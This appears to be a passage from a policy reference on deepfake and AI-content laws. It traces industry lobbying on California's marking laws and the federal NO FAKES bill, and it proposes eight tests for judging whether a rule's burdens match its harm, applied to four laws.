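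Both explanations could be true, and reputation may have mattered too. In the same month, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill, so it had a reason to be seen supporting a milder one. The timing is consistent with that motive but is not evidence of it.

Adobe told Jackson that it had provided technical expertise to help create AB 3211. It therefore took some part in the drafting, which is more than most records show, but it didn't say which clauses, if any, it changed. To find out, someone would have to compare its advice with each amendment. The first explanation would be more convincing if the amendments only removed duties that nobody could perform, and the second if they also added wording that only C2PA's members could easily satisfy.

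### Two bills that don't fit a simple story

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a public-interest group, sponsored AB 853, which added duties for platforms and camera makers. CITED was the only registered supporter in the Assembly committee's April 2025 analysis. TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill, complaining that it ignored "fringe or noncompliant actors" outside the large platforms. They also wanted it to require only one product with provenance data from each camera maker, but the enacted law covers every new camera model.

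This is poor evidence that large companies designed the law to exclude competitors. But a company can oppose a law and still profit from it later. AB 853 relies on standard provenance data, and the opponents mention in their letter that many of the platforms belonged to C2PA. Those platforms lost the argument about whether to have a law, but they would still help write the standard it depends on.

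SB 1000 made every small developer mark its output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes praise for this change from two public-interest groups, CITED and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The quoted parts of a letter from TechNet, the large companies' trade group, do not mention the user threshold. If large companies wanted the burden to fall on start-ups, one might expect TechNet to have asked for the change.

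TechNet welcomed the removal of the duty to offer visible labels. Its June letter can't have caused that change, because the bill's author, Josh Becker, had made it by March, but an earlier conversation might have.

In the letter, TechNet also asked for an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, looser limits on the data that developers may keep from their verification tools, and rules that bind licensees directly so that developers don't have to police them. The final text published by CalMatters grants much of the last request by requiring a licensee that gets a notice to fix its system or stop using it. It has no exemption for systems supplied to businesses, and developers may still keep only the personal data "strictly necessary" to comply. CITED didn't get its main request, to keep the option of a visible label.

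Committee analyses can also quote letters about an earlier draft of a bill. The June analysis includes CITED's praise for removing the vague term "interactive experiences" from the list of exemptions, although Becker had just put the term back. He later took it out again.

Legislative staff checked the final positions on 25 August 2026, the day the Assembly passed the bill by 72 votes to 0. They listed no opponents and three supporters, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Transparency Coalition.ai and the company ForensicVB. TechNet, CITED and Disability Rights California had offered support if the legislature amended the bill, but none is on the final lists. Their absence may not mean they changed position, because those lists have headings only for support and opposition. In April, a Senate committee had quoted CITED's conditional letter at length but left CITED off the list underneath.

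No AI developer or platform appears on the final lists under its own name. GitHub's coalition and WITNESS are also missing, although both had publicly asked for changes, so "None received" under opposition means only that nobody had registered as an opponent. Staff described the bill as the product of "many stakeholder conversations", but the lists do not show who took part in them. The lists also include none of the small developers the bill was about to cover, many of whom had probably never heard of it.

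### Who supports the NO FAKES bill, and who opposes it

The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn named 37 endorsers when the bill's sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026. That count slightly overstates the breadth of support because it includes both the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and its three largest members. But the list also includes groups that often disagree, such as film studios and SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents their actors.

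| Group | Position | Stated reason | Plausible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Warner, Sony Music | For | People should control their own voice and likeness | Suing over clones of their artists and licensing approved ones |
| Disney and other film studios | For | Stop abusive replicas but protect storytelling | Clear licensing rules, and exceptions for films about real people |
| SAG-AFTRA | For | Protect human creativity and identity | Members' pay and bargaining power |
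| RAINN and other anti-abuse groups | For | Survivors should be able to hold platforms accountable | New legal rights for the people they serve |
| YouTube | For | Protect creators and viewers under a clear national rule | It already has matching software and needs good relations with record companies |
| OpenAI | For | Prevent misuse of voices and likenesses | Makers of general-purpose tools escape liability |
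| NetChoice | Against the current text | Penalties will cause over-removal, and state laws will still conflict | Its members would bear the costs |
| EFF and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) | Against the current text | The bill makes it easier to suppress satire and commentary | Their donors expect them to defend speech |

The last column is inference. For example, CQ-Roll Call (2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA's open letter had 16,000 signatures, and the union's interest in its members' pay doesn't mean the signers were insincere. A few supporters are open about money. Getty Images said the bill would strengthen the business of licensing creative work. The American Medical Association said criminals use deepfakes to promote dangerous treatments, a reason with no obvious commercial side.

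Stated reasons are easier to check than motives. RIAA promises "one national rule" in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). NetChoice correctly replies that the bill preserves every state law on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025. RIAA also cites a finding that 92% of consumers worry about deepfakes, but someone can worry about them without wanting a likeness right that may last 70 years after death.

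The RIAA also counts "free speech advocates" among the bill's supporters. None of the 37 endorsers works mainly on free speech, and the EFF, FIRE and the American Civil Liberties Union signed a letter in June 2026 urging senators not to advance the bill as written.

Opponents also make mistakes. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told S&P Global (2026) that people could lose their likeness rights in bankruptcy, although the sponsors' substitute text forbids this. S&P Global also reported that Public Knowledge "did not oppose" the bill, but the EFF names it as a signatory of the critical letter. Either description can be fair for a group that wants a very different bill, but anyone making a simple count of supporters and opponents has to assign the group to one side.

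A trade group's letter is also weak evidence of what any one member wants. NetChoice's members have included Google and TikTok, which both back a bill that NetChoice opposes. BSA and its members were on different sides of AB 3211 at different times.

### When the technology companies joined

OpenAI and IBM endorsed the NO FAKES Act in July 2024. Senator Blackburn's office lists both as endorsers in *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals' Voices and Likenesses*. The headline of Music Business Worldwide's April 2025 article, *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced in US*, wrongly suggests that OpenAI had just endorsed the bill.

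The 2024 text already protected general-purpose tools. According to *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024), a toolmaker would be liable only if its product was designed mainly for unauthorised replicas, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for making them. OpenAI supported a bill that posed little risk to its main products. It may have asked for that protection or endorsed the bill because the protection was already there.

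YouTube first appears on the April 2025 list in *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Klobuchar's office. Two changes in that year's text suited YouTube, which had run Content ID for years. Mondaq's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act with Broader Industry Support* reports a new statement that online services need not monitor for replicas before receiving a notice. After a notice, a site had to block later uploads that matched the removed file, a requirement that CCIA said went further than copyright law. The headline of EFF's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* (2025) called the new version "so much worse".

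YouTube said in its announcement that it had "worked closely" with the bill's sponsors, and with the RIAA and the film studios' association, to reach a consensus. YouTube thereby admitted influencing the bill as a whole, but the statement doesn't connect it to either change. A month later, YouTube's head of music policy gave senators two other reasons. In *Written Testimony of Suzana Carlos*, Carlos (2025) argued that a national law would replace inconsistent state rules, and that AI laws should not punish companies for tools with legitimate uses. Both policies would help Google, but a small developer could make the same arguments.

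TikTok joined the list in 2026. Adobe and Amazon, which Music Business Worldwide had counted as supporters in 2025, are not on it. The sponsors had meanwhile added the counter-notice, an exemption for libraries and some "technical fixes" for music streaming services. The Digital Media Association, which represents those services, welcomed the fixes but wanted more changes, and Spotify took a similar position. The announcement quotes both at length among the endorsements, so a hasty reader could mistake them for full supporters.

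Critics of the bill also influenced it. The most visible result was the counter-notice, which Manatt traced to their complaints. In a July 2025 letter that CDT (2025) published, civil society groups had already thanked senators for earlier revisions but argued that the bill still endangered lawful speech.

### What companies put in writing

Federal agencies, unlike Congress, usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. A company could try to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer, which scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in comments on AI.

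The researchers found 40 requests for comment from 10 federal agencies. All 40 had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance, and together they had attracted 13,698 comments. Removing very short comments, mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664. The researchers used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted the commenters into businesses, trade associations, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and individuals.

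For comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but after correction for multiple comparisons, this was no more common among businesses than among other organisations. In that part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and civil society groups were the largest category among the 38.

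Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a reasonable reading, but the study counts citations and does not measure whether an agency changed a rule because of them. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that some companies leave the evidence to their associations. A company with good access to officials may also have less need to write a persuasive comment.

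When the researchers checked the model against documents they had marked by hand, about a fifth of the citations it extracted did not match. They also write that businesses cite their own research more often than other commenters do, but in their table the share of research works cited that were the commenter's own is 40% for universities and 16% for businesses. The comments covered AI in general, so they may not reflect how companies argue about deepfakes.

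### What would count as evidence of influence

Good evidence that a company influenced a law requires an earlier draft, a dated request from the company and a later text that matches the request. SB 1000's change from mandatory licence termination to the option of sending a notice meets this standard, because it followed objections from GitHub's coalition and TechNet's request for direct duties on licensees. Industry very probably influenced that clause, although small developers also benefited from the change.

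A match between a lobbying request and the enacted law is weaker evidence of influence when someone else made the same request. TechNet and CCIA wanted AB 853's camera requirements phased in, and the enacted law delays them until 2028. But committee staff also suggested a delay, in the same analysis that quotes the trade groups' letter. The legislature might have listened to either, or it might have noticed on its own that no smartphone on the market could yet do what the bill required.

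The records don't show who, if anyone, requested another change to AB 853. The April 2025 draft included advertising networks among the large platforms that must show provenance data, but the definition now in force leaves them out. This could matter to the public, because an advertising network can place a scam with a celebrity deepfake on thousands of websites. The change could have an innocent explanation, since a network doesn't control the pages where a label would appear. The trade groups had called the bill's definition of a platform "expansive", but the quoted parts of their letter complain about embedded and linked content, not advertising. The letters and emails that Wicks's office received between the April draft and the final vote would be needed to find out whether an advertising company asked for the change.

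## Tests for judging whether a rule's burdens match its harm

Lobbying records can sometimes show who changed a clause, but not whether the change was bad. Judging that requires comparing the clause with the harm it is meant to reduce. The eight tests below are this reference's own proposal for making that comparison. No court or agency applies them as a set, but they adapt ideas from proportionality review, cost-benefit analysis and research on capture.

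Courts in the EU, Germany and Canada use proportionality review to decide whether a law restricts people's rights too much. They ask whether the law has a legitimate aim and can advance it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the restriction is excessive for what it achieves. The tests on harm, reach, narrower rules and exemptions adapt these questions.

Cost-benefit analysis means estimating a rule's costs and benefits in numbers. Since 1981, US presidents have required most federal agencies to do this for major rules, but Congress and state legislatures can pass a law without it. The tests on who bears the burden and on measuring results come from cost-benefit analysis.

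The tests about outsiders and supporters come from research on capture, such as the work of Wei and colleagues. The tests mostly check whether a rule's result is bad for the public, so a rule can fail them through poor drafting alone.

### Is a specific harm named and measured?

A law passes this test if its text or official record identifies who is harmed and how, and if surveys, court records or audits show roughly how often this happens. "Protecting trust" is too vague, because lawmakers could claim that almost any rule about media does it.

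The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) easily passes the test of whether a law identifies the harm it addresses. Its official title refers to removing "nonconsensual intimate visual depictions", and several surveys have counted the victims of such images. California's original marking law, *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), opens with definitions and never identifies a harm. The attached summary mentions deepfakes only in describing an earlier law.

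SB 1000 added a list of purposes to the Act. In the text that CalMatters publishes, these purposes include combating disinformation about public health and elections, and preventing fraud and extortion. The list leaves out sexual images, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included in its analysis, so the list fits the remedy better.

Requiring measurements can delay action on harms that are hard to count. In 2024, Ball wanted fabricated evidence in court to get urgent attention, even though nobody had yet demonstrated the harm. A legislature that waited for statistics might not act until courts had convicted innocent people. A plausible but unmeasured harm can justify a rule that is temporary or imposes little burden, while a burdensome permanent rule needs better evidence.

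Two honest reviewers may also start from different evidence. Tran and colleagues cite research on the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side.

### What share of the harm can the rule reach?

The best evidence would come from a random sample of harmful items. For each one, investigators would find out which tool made it, whether the tool added a mark, whether a platform showed a label and whether the label changed the outcome. Nobody has done this for a marking law, so the numbers below are invented to show how the estimate works.

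Suppose people post 10,000 fake images in a year, each of which would harm someone. Tools covered by the law make 30% of these images and mark 80% of those they make. Platforms detect the mark and label 30% of the marked images, and 10% of the labels prevent the harm.

10,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 72

The law prevents 72 harms, or 0.72% of the total. The next table shows what happens if one input rises to 100% while the others stay the same.

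| Input | Starting value | Harms prevented if it rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Images made with covered tools | 30% | 240 |
| Those images that carry a mark | 80% | 90 |
| Marks that survive and produce a label | 30% | 240 |
| Labels that prevent harm | 10% | 720 |

Stricter enforcement against developers who fail to mark their output could prevent at most 18 more harms. The effect of labels on viewers has by far the most room for improvement, but a legislature cannot order viewers to respond to them. If labels do nothing for a particular harm, a labeling law prevents none of it, however many tools the law covers.

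The estimate can also show how much more harm a change to the law might prevent, and at what cost. Suppose removing a user threshold brings 1,000 small developers under the law, each spends $3,000 a year on compliance, and the share of harmful images from covered tools rises from 30% to 35%. The law then prevents 84 harms, 12 more than before, at a cost of $250,000 per additional harm prevented. If the share rises to 45% instead, the law prevents 36 more harms than before, at about $83,000 each. California removed its threshold without knowing which case was closer to the truth.

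By contrast, doubling the share of marks that produce a label would prevent another 72 harms. WITNESS reports that provenance data mostly disappears after generation, when someone disables the marking or another service reprocesses the file. If so, keeping marks intact might prevent more harm than extending the rule to more developers.

A single estimate such as 72 harms prevented looks more precise than it is. If coverage could lie between 20% and 40%, marking between 70% and 90%, display between 20% and 60%, and the effect of labels between 5% and 20%, the law might prevent as few as 14 harms or as many as 432. People may also switch to tools that add no marks. If a third of those who made harmful images with covered tools did so, the starting estimate would fall from 72 to 48.

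The average labeling rate can also overstate a law's benefit, because the worst offenders are the most likely to remove marks. Suppose careless people post half of the 10,000 images and deliberate deceivers post the other half, and each deliberate fake does ten times as much damage as a careless one. If marks lead to labels on 50% of the careless images and 10% of the deliberate ones, the average is still 30% and the law still prevents 72 harms. But 60 of those harms are from careless images, so the law prevents only 0.33% of the total damage.

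A removal law works only if the victim finds the image and complains, the platform complies, and the removal comes before most of the damage. No fixed percentage of harm prevented separates a pass from a failure. Preventing 1% of a grave harm can justify a light duty, but a rule fails if even an optimistic estimate of the harm it prevents is tiny compared with its burden.

### Do burdens fall on those who contribute to the harm or can cheaply prevent it?

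A social network may have had no part in making a fake nude, but it can delete one in seconds. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party best placed to prevent a harm the "cheapest cost avoider". This idea needs a limit. A woman could reduce her own risk, at no expense, by deleting every photograph of herself from the internet, but a rule that relied on her doing so would be unjust.

To apply the test, a reviewer lists everyone who must do something or loses something because of the rule, including people the law never mentions. The reviewer then estimates the burden on each and asks how each contributes to the harm. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove copies that they can find with reasonable efforts, and the FTC can act if they fail to "reasonably comply". That wording may let the agency expect less from a site run by two volunteers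 than from Meta.

The person whose lawful picture is removed by mistake is in a worse position. She can't sue a platform that acted in good faith, so she bears the harm of the error even though she did nothing wrong and could not have prevented it.

The Senate text of the NO FAKES bill places an odd burden on people who contest a removal. Someone who files a counter-notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies owes at least $25,000, five times the minimum for posting the replica. In a lawsuit over a replica, a plaintiff who wins always recovers reasonable legal fees, while a defendant who wins recovers them only if the court finds that the plaintiff sued in bad faith. These risks may deter a satirist from exercising his rights even if he is fairly sure of them.

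Estimates of who can prevent a harm cheaply often come from the companies that would pay, or from their competitors, so a reviewer should look for costs that someone else can check, such as published licence fees.

### Would existing law or a narrower rule do as well?

A rule fails this test if a narrower version would protect nearly everyone the original protects and burden far fewer people. Because it is easy to claim that a narrower version exists, the person proposing it should write it down and identify which victims would lose protection.

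SB 1000 fails this test. The legislature could have covered developers of every size but exempted tools that cannot make a picture a reasonable person would take for real. That would spare the student who generates botanical drawings, and it is hard to think of a victim it would hurt. The legislature had already seen the idea, because a draft of the bill applied the same condition to video games.

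A better rule against fraud might target advertising instead of relying on marks. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on changing its rule against impersonating businesses and government, or acting against advertising practices that spread such scams, according to Newsroom America. A rule about advertising could cover a fake endorsement whether the criminal used a deepfake, an old photograph or plain text.

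The Take It Down Act met a need, since platforms had ignored complaints about intimate images, but it could be somewhat narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* discusses how the law limits the crime of publishing an adult's image when the subject is a matter of public concern. But a removal request doesn't have to include information that would help the platform determine whether a picture is evidence of a politician's misconduct.

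Opponents of a new rule can misuse the test by citing a general law that nobody enforces. Britain's existing law, for example, did not stop Grok's images. A reviewer should ask whether any victim has used the law successfully, how long it took and what it cost.

### Do thresholds and exemptions follow risk?

An exemption passes if the people it exempts cause little of the harm. It fails if it treats equally risky products differently because of their owner's size, industry or business model. The Texas and Louisiana truck limits, which depended on how many railroad stations a truck served, failed this test.

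The Build, a blog for software engineers, estimated that SB 942's threshold of a million monthly users covered perhaps a dozen companies. The threshold has some connection to risk, because popular tools can make more fakes, but it left out smaller sites built for abuse.

The original Act required hidden marks in content that a system "created". SB 1000 extended this requirement to content that a system "altered", which fits the risk better because many deepfakes begin as a real photograph of the victim.

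Both California and the sponsors of the NO FAKES bill made an exception for video games. The bill's latest version does not treat material that players generate or customise inside a game as user-uploaded material. These exceptions may do little harm, as most game characters could not fool anybody. But games are becoming more realistic, and an exception defined by industry will still apply if the industry's products become more deceptive.

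These tests are hard to apply mainly because data on harm rarely show which tool was used. Large services can account for the most complaints just because investigators have had more practice at recognising their output, and this can make a threshold look sensible when it isn't justified by the harm.

### Can outsiders comply on fair terms?

A government could test a rule by asking ten small developers to comply with it and recording their hours, fees and failures. The rule would pass if they could comply using public specifications and free or reasonably priced tools, without a competitor's permission. It would fail if they had to license a rival's watermark at whatever price the rival chose.

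Legal uncertainty is part of a rule's burden. The Build points out that California's exception for what is not "technically feasible" might excuse developers of open-weight models completely, or courts might read it so narrowly that publishing such a model is illegal. A large company can ask its lawyers about this, but a student may decide not to publish.

Outsiders who say a rule excludes them should give examples. Kühn complained that GitHub and its allies had not identified a single system that the licence clause in California's law would block. That criticism is fair when the claim is about existing projects, but outsiders can't name any projects that a rule discouraged people from starting.

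A successful trial can also go out of date. If small developers all depend on one company's free certificate or checking tool, they can comply only as long as that company keeps offering it for free.

### Would supporters accept a version with equal protection and no advantage for them?

A reviewer identifies the clause that helps one of the rule's supporters, then removes the advantage without weakening protection for victims. A watermark vendor could support the same durability requirement and promise to license its patents for free. Record companies could support a NO FAKES bill that let them sue only at the singer's request and ended the right ten years after the singer's death.

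Public positions on actual amendments are the best evidence. Record companies continued to endorse the NO FAKES bill in 2026 after its sponsors added the counter-notice procedure that Manatt describes, so they were willing to accept some limit on removals. They gave up little, though, because the procedure is so hard to use. Nobody seems to have asked them publicly about giving up the long renewals.

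A supporter who refuses a fairer version of a rule may still be sincere. A record company, for example, may honestly believe that singers need its lawyers. And a company that knows the legislature will never vote on a fairer version can safely say it would accept one.

This is the least important of the eight tests because it is about motives, and a good rule is still good even if its supporters are greedy. It is most useful for finding clauses that protect nobody, which a legislature could remove.

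### Will anyone measure the results and revise the rule?

A law passes this test if it specifies what to measure, who will measure it and when legislators must review the results. Measurement should begin before the law takes effect, so that there is a baseline for comparison.

California requires developers to collect users' feedback on their checking tools and use it in any attempt to improve them. The feedback may improve the tools, but it won't show whether fewer people believe fakes. The number of marked files is also a poor measure, because it measures how often companies apply a mark, not how often the mark helps anyone.

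A useful audit would take fairly little work. The September 2026 audit of news-related posts found only 43 deepfakes, so its estimate of the labelling rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that to about 5 points would take about 340 deepfakes, which means checking about 3,200 posts if deepfakes are as common as they were in that audit.

Rules need revision as technology changes. Ball warned that a law requiring a particular marking standard could keep it in use after better ones appeared. California partly avoids this by referring to standards in general, but nothing requires a standards body to check whether its revisions reduce harm.

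Even a careful review can produce the wrong answer if the harm is rare or victims hide it, so failing to detect an improvement does not show that there was none.

### The tests applied to four laws

The second column covers SB 942 as the legislature first passed it. The third covers the whole Act after SB 1000, including the earlier amendment for platforms, cameras and model hosts.

| Test | SB 942 as enacted | Act as amended by SB 1000 | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES bill |
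|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named and measured | Fail: the text identifies no harm | Partial: it lists harms, but measurements are weak for most | Pass: surveys have counted many victims | Partial: good evidence of abuse, little on lost income |
| Reach | Unknown: no data on large tools' share of harm | Unknown: no data on the share from small tools | Unknown: no data on how many images victims find and report | Unknown: it misses scam calls, and no data cover the rest |
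| Fair burdens | Pass: large developers can mark cheaply | Partial: it covers careless apps but also harmless tools | Partial: fair to platforms, hard on people whose lawful images disappear | Partial: it spares general-purpose tools but burdens satirists |
| No better alternative | Unknown: large companies might have marked anyway | Fail: it could exempt tools that cannot make realistic images | Pass: platforms had ignored victims' complaints | Fail: a shorter, personal right would protect ordinary people |
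| Exemptions follow risk | Partial: user numbers are a rough guide | Partial: it closes the size gap but ignores realism | Pass: small sites get no exemption | Partial: it protects satire, but renewals follow commercial use |
| Fair terms for outsiders | Partial: small firms are exempt, but growing ones need their own checking tool | Unknown: it allows shared tools, but nobody has measured the cost | Pass: a small site can usually manage with a form and daily checks | Partial: basic matching is free, but many notices could overwhelm a growing site |
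| Supporters would give up their advantage | Unknown: no recorded answer | Unknown: no recorded answer | Pass: supporters have no clear commercial advantage to give up | Unknown: no recorded answer on renewals or company lawsuits |
| Measurement and revision | Fail: no review or expiry date | Fail: only some rules on assistive technology expire | Unknown: complaints to the FTC cannot show speed or error rates | Fail: no review clause |

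Reach is the most important test, but none of the four laws clearly passes or fails it. The Take It Down Act has the best results overall, partly because it deals with one well-documented harm. It is still flawed because it offers no appeal to people whose lawful images are removed.

Counting how many tests a rule passes would be a mistake, because the tests overlap. The long renewals in the NO FAKES bill, for example, count against it under more than one test. A single failure can also be decisive, since a fair, well-drafted rule that prevents no harm still wastes money.

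Whether SB 1000 improved on SB 942 depends mostly on the missing figure for small tools' share of the harm.

### When the tests give the wrong answer

*A sound rule can favour incumbents.* Suppose a law requires image generators to refuse to undress photographs of real people. A large developer may already have a good filter, while a start-up must build or buy one and could go out of business. The rule does badly on fairness to outsiders, but it stops abuse at its source. A legislature should look for ways to help the start-up comply before giving up the protection.

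A captured rule can be small and cheap to comply with. If a company persuades a legislature to delete two words from a definition, the rule may cost everybody less, and tests that look for heavy burdens will miss the change. The removal of advertising networks from California's platform duties was a change of this size, regardless of who asked for it. A reviewer therefore needs to run the reach estimate on earlier drafts as well as the final text.

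*An exemption for small firms can leave a harm untouched.* A size threshold is the simplest way to give outsiders fair terms, because it exempts them from the rule. But two people can run a nudification site, and a small site can harm people as badly as a large one. If a rule does well on fair terms and badly on reach, the exemption is the first clause to examine.

A strict law can still favour incumbents if it starts years late or the responsible agency never brings a case. In a small example of such leniency, SB 1000 requires courts to drop any lawsuit filed before the amendment under the Act's main penalty clause if the amended Act permits what the company did. A large developer that failed to offer visible labels in August 2026 would benefit. This provision may reflect the view that the old duty was a mistake, and it covers less than two months, but a reviewer who read only the list of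 duties would not notice it.

Researchers can overlook enforcement too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees talked mostly about what rules contained, and much less about how agencies enforced them.

The tests can also favour those who benefit from having no rule. Opponents can always demand another study, and companies often hold the data it would need. A platform that won't let researchers count deepfakes should not be able to cite the missing count against regulation. When a company withholds evidence, a legislature could reasonably require disclosure first and decide on heavier duties later.

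Finally, a rule's failure on one of these tests does not show who caused it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so an official may discuss a company's argument at length without acting on it.

### How to repair a rule that fails

*Shared free tools* help when outsiders cannot comply on fair terms. In an invented example, 2,000 small developers would spend $10 million in total if each bought a $5,000 checking tool, while a public body might run one tool for all of them for $1 million a year. The saving is plausible because most of the software would be the same.

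Since California already accepts third-party detection tools, the state could pay for one and let anyone inspect its code. The state would have to limit bulk testing because, as Ball notes, people can keep editing a file and rechecking it with a public detector until the mark disappears. It should also let several organisations run copies, so that no single operator could prevent a competitor's marks from being read.

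*Tiered duties* help when a single threshold is too crude. Under SB 942, a developer had no duties until it passed a million users, when all of them applied at once, which gave it a reason to stay just below that number. A better law could require every developer of a realistic image generator to keep any existing marking function switched on. Developers with more than 100,000 users could also have to add a durable watermark, and those with more than a million could also have to publish tests of how well the watermark survives.

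The lighter tiers should not apply to tools designed for abuse, however few users they have. The law should also count all services under the same control together, or a company could split one large website into several small ones to qualify for a lighter tier. Fines based on turnover, as in the EU, would matter to a large company without ruining a student.

*Penalties for false complaints* help when the burden falls on people who post lawful material. The NO FAKES bill includes such a penalty, but the Take It Down Act does not. Suppose a record company sends 10,000 automated notices, 4% of them are false, and 2% of the false ones lead to a $25,000 penalty. The company would pay $200,000, giving it good reason to check its notices more carefully.

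A penalty for false reports works less well against an anonymous harasser, and it could frighten real victims out of reporting. The NO FAKES bill's good-faith standard is reasonable for a record company with a legal department, but Congress should punish a teenager who reports a fake nude in a panic only if the teenager deliberately lied. It should also lower the $25,000 minimum penalty for individuals who file a careless counter-notice.

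Punishing false complaints does not give platforms a reason to keep lawful material online, but Congress could create one by protecting them from lawsuits over mistaken removals only when they offer an appeal. In cases about intimate images, the picture could stay offline during the appeal, and the platform could keep each side's address secret from the other. This would give someone wrongly accused a way to get the picture restored without reducing a real victim's protection in the meantime.

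*Expiry dates* help when nobody plans to measure a rule's results. California could end the duty for its smallest developers after three years unless an independent audit showed that covering them had reduced harm. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence, and supporters of the duty would have a reason to collect it. But an expiry date also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law, so it suits a technical duty with uncertain benefits better than a victim's right to have an image removed.

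Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, and a developer who falsely claims this status owes $50,000 a day. The $50,000 penalty expires on 1 January 2029, but the ban on false claims does not. The Act's ordinary $5,000 penalty does not apply to that ban, so unless the legislature amends the Act, a false claim in 2030 would be illegal but carry neither penalty.
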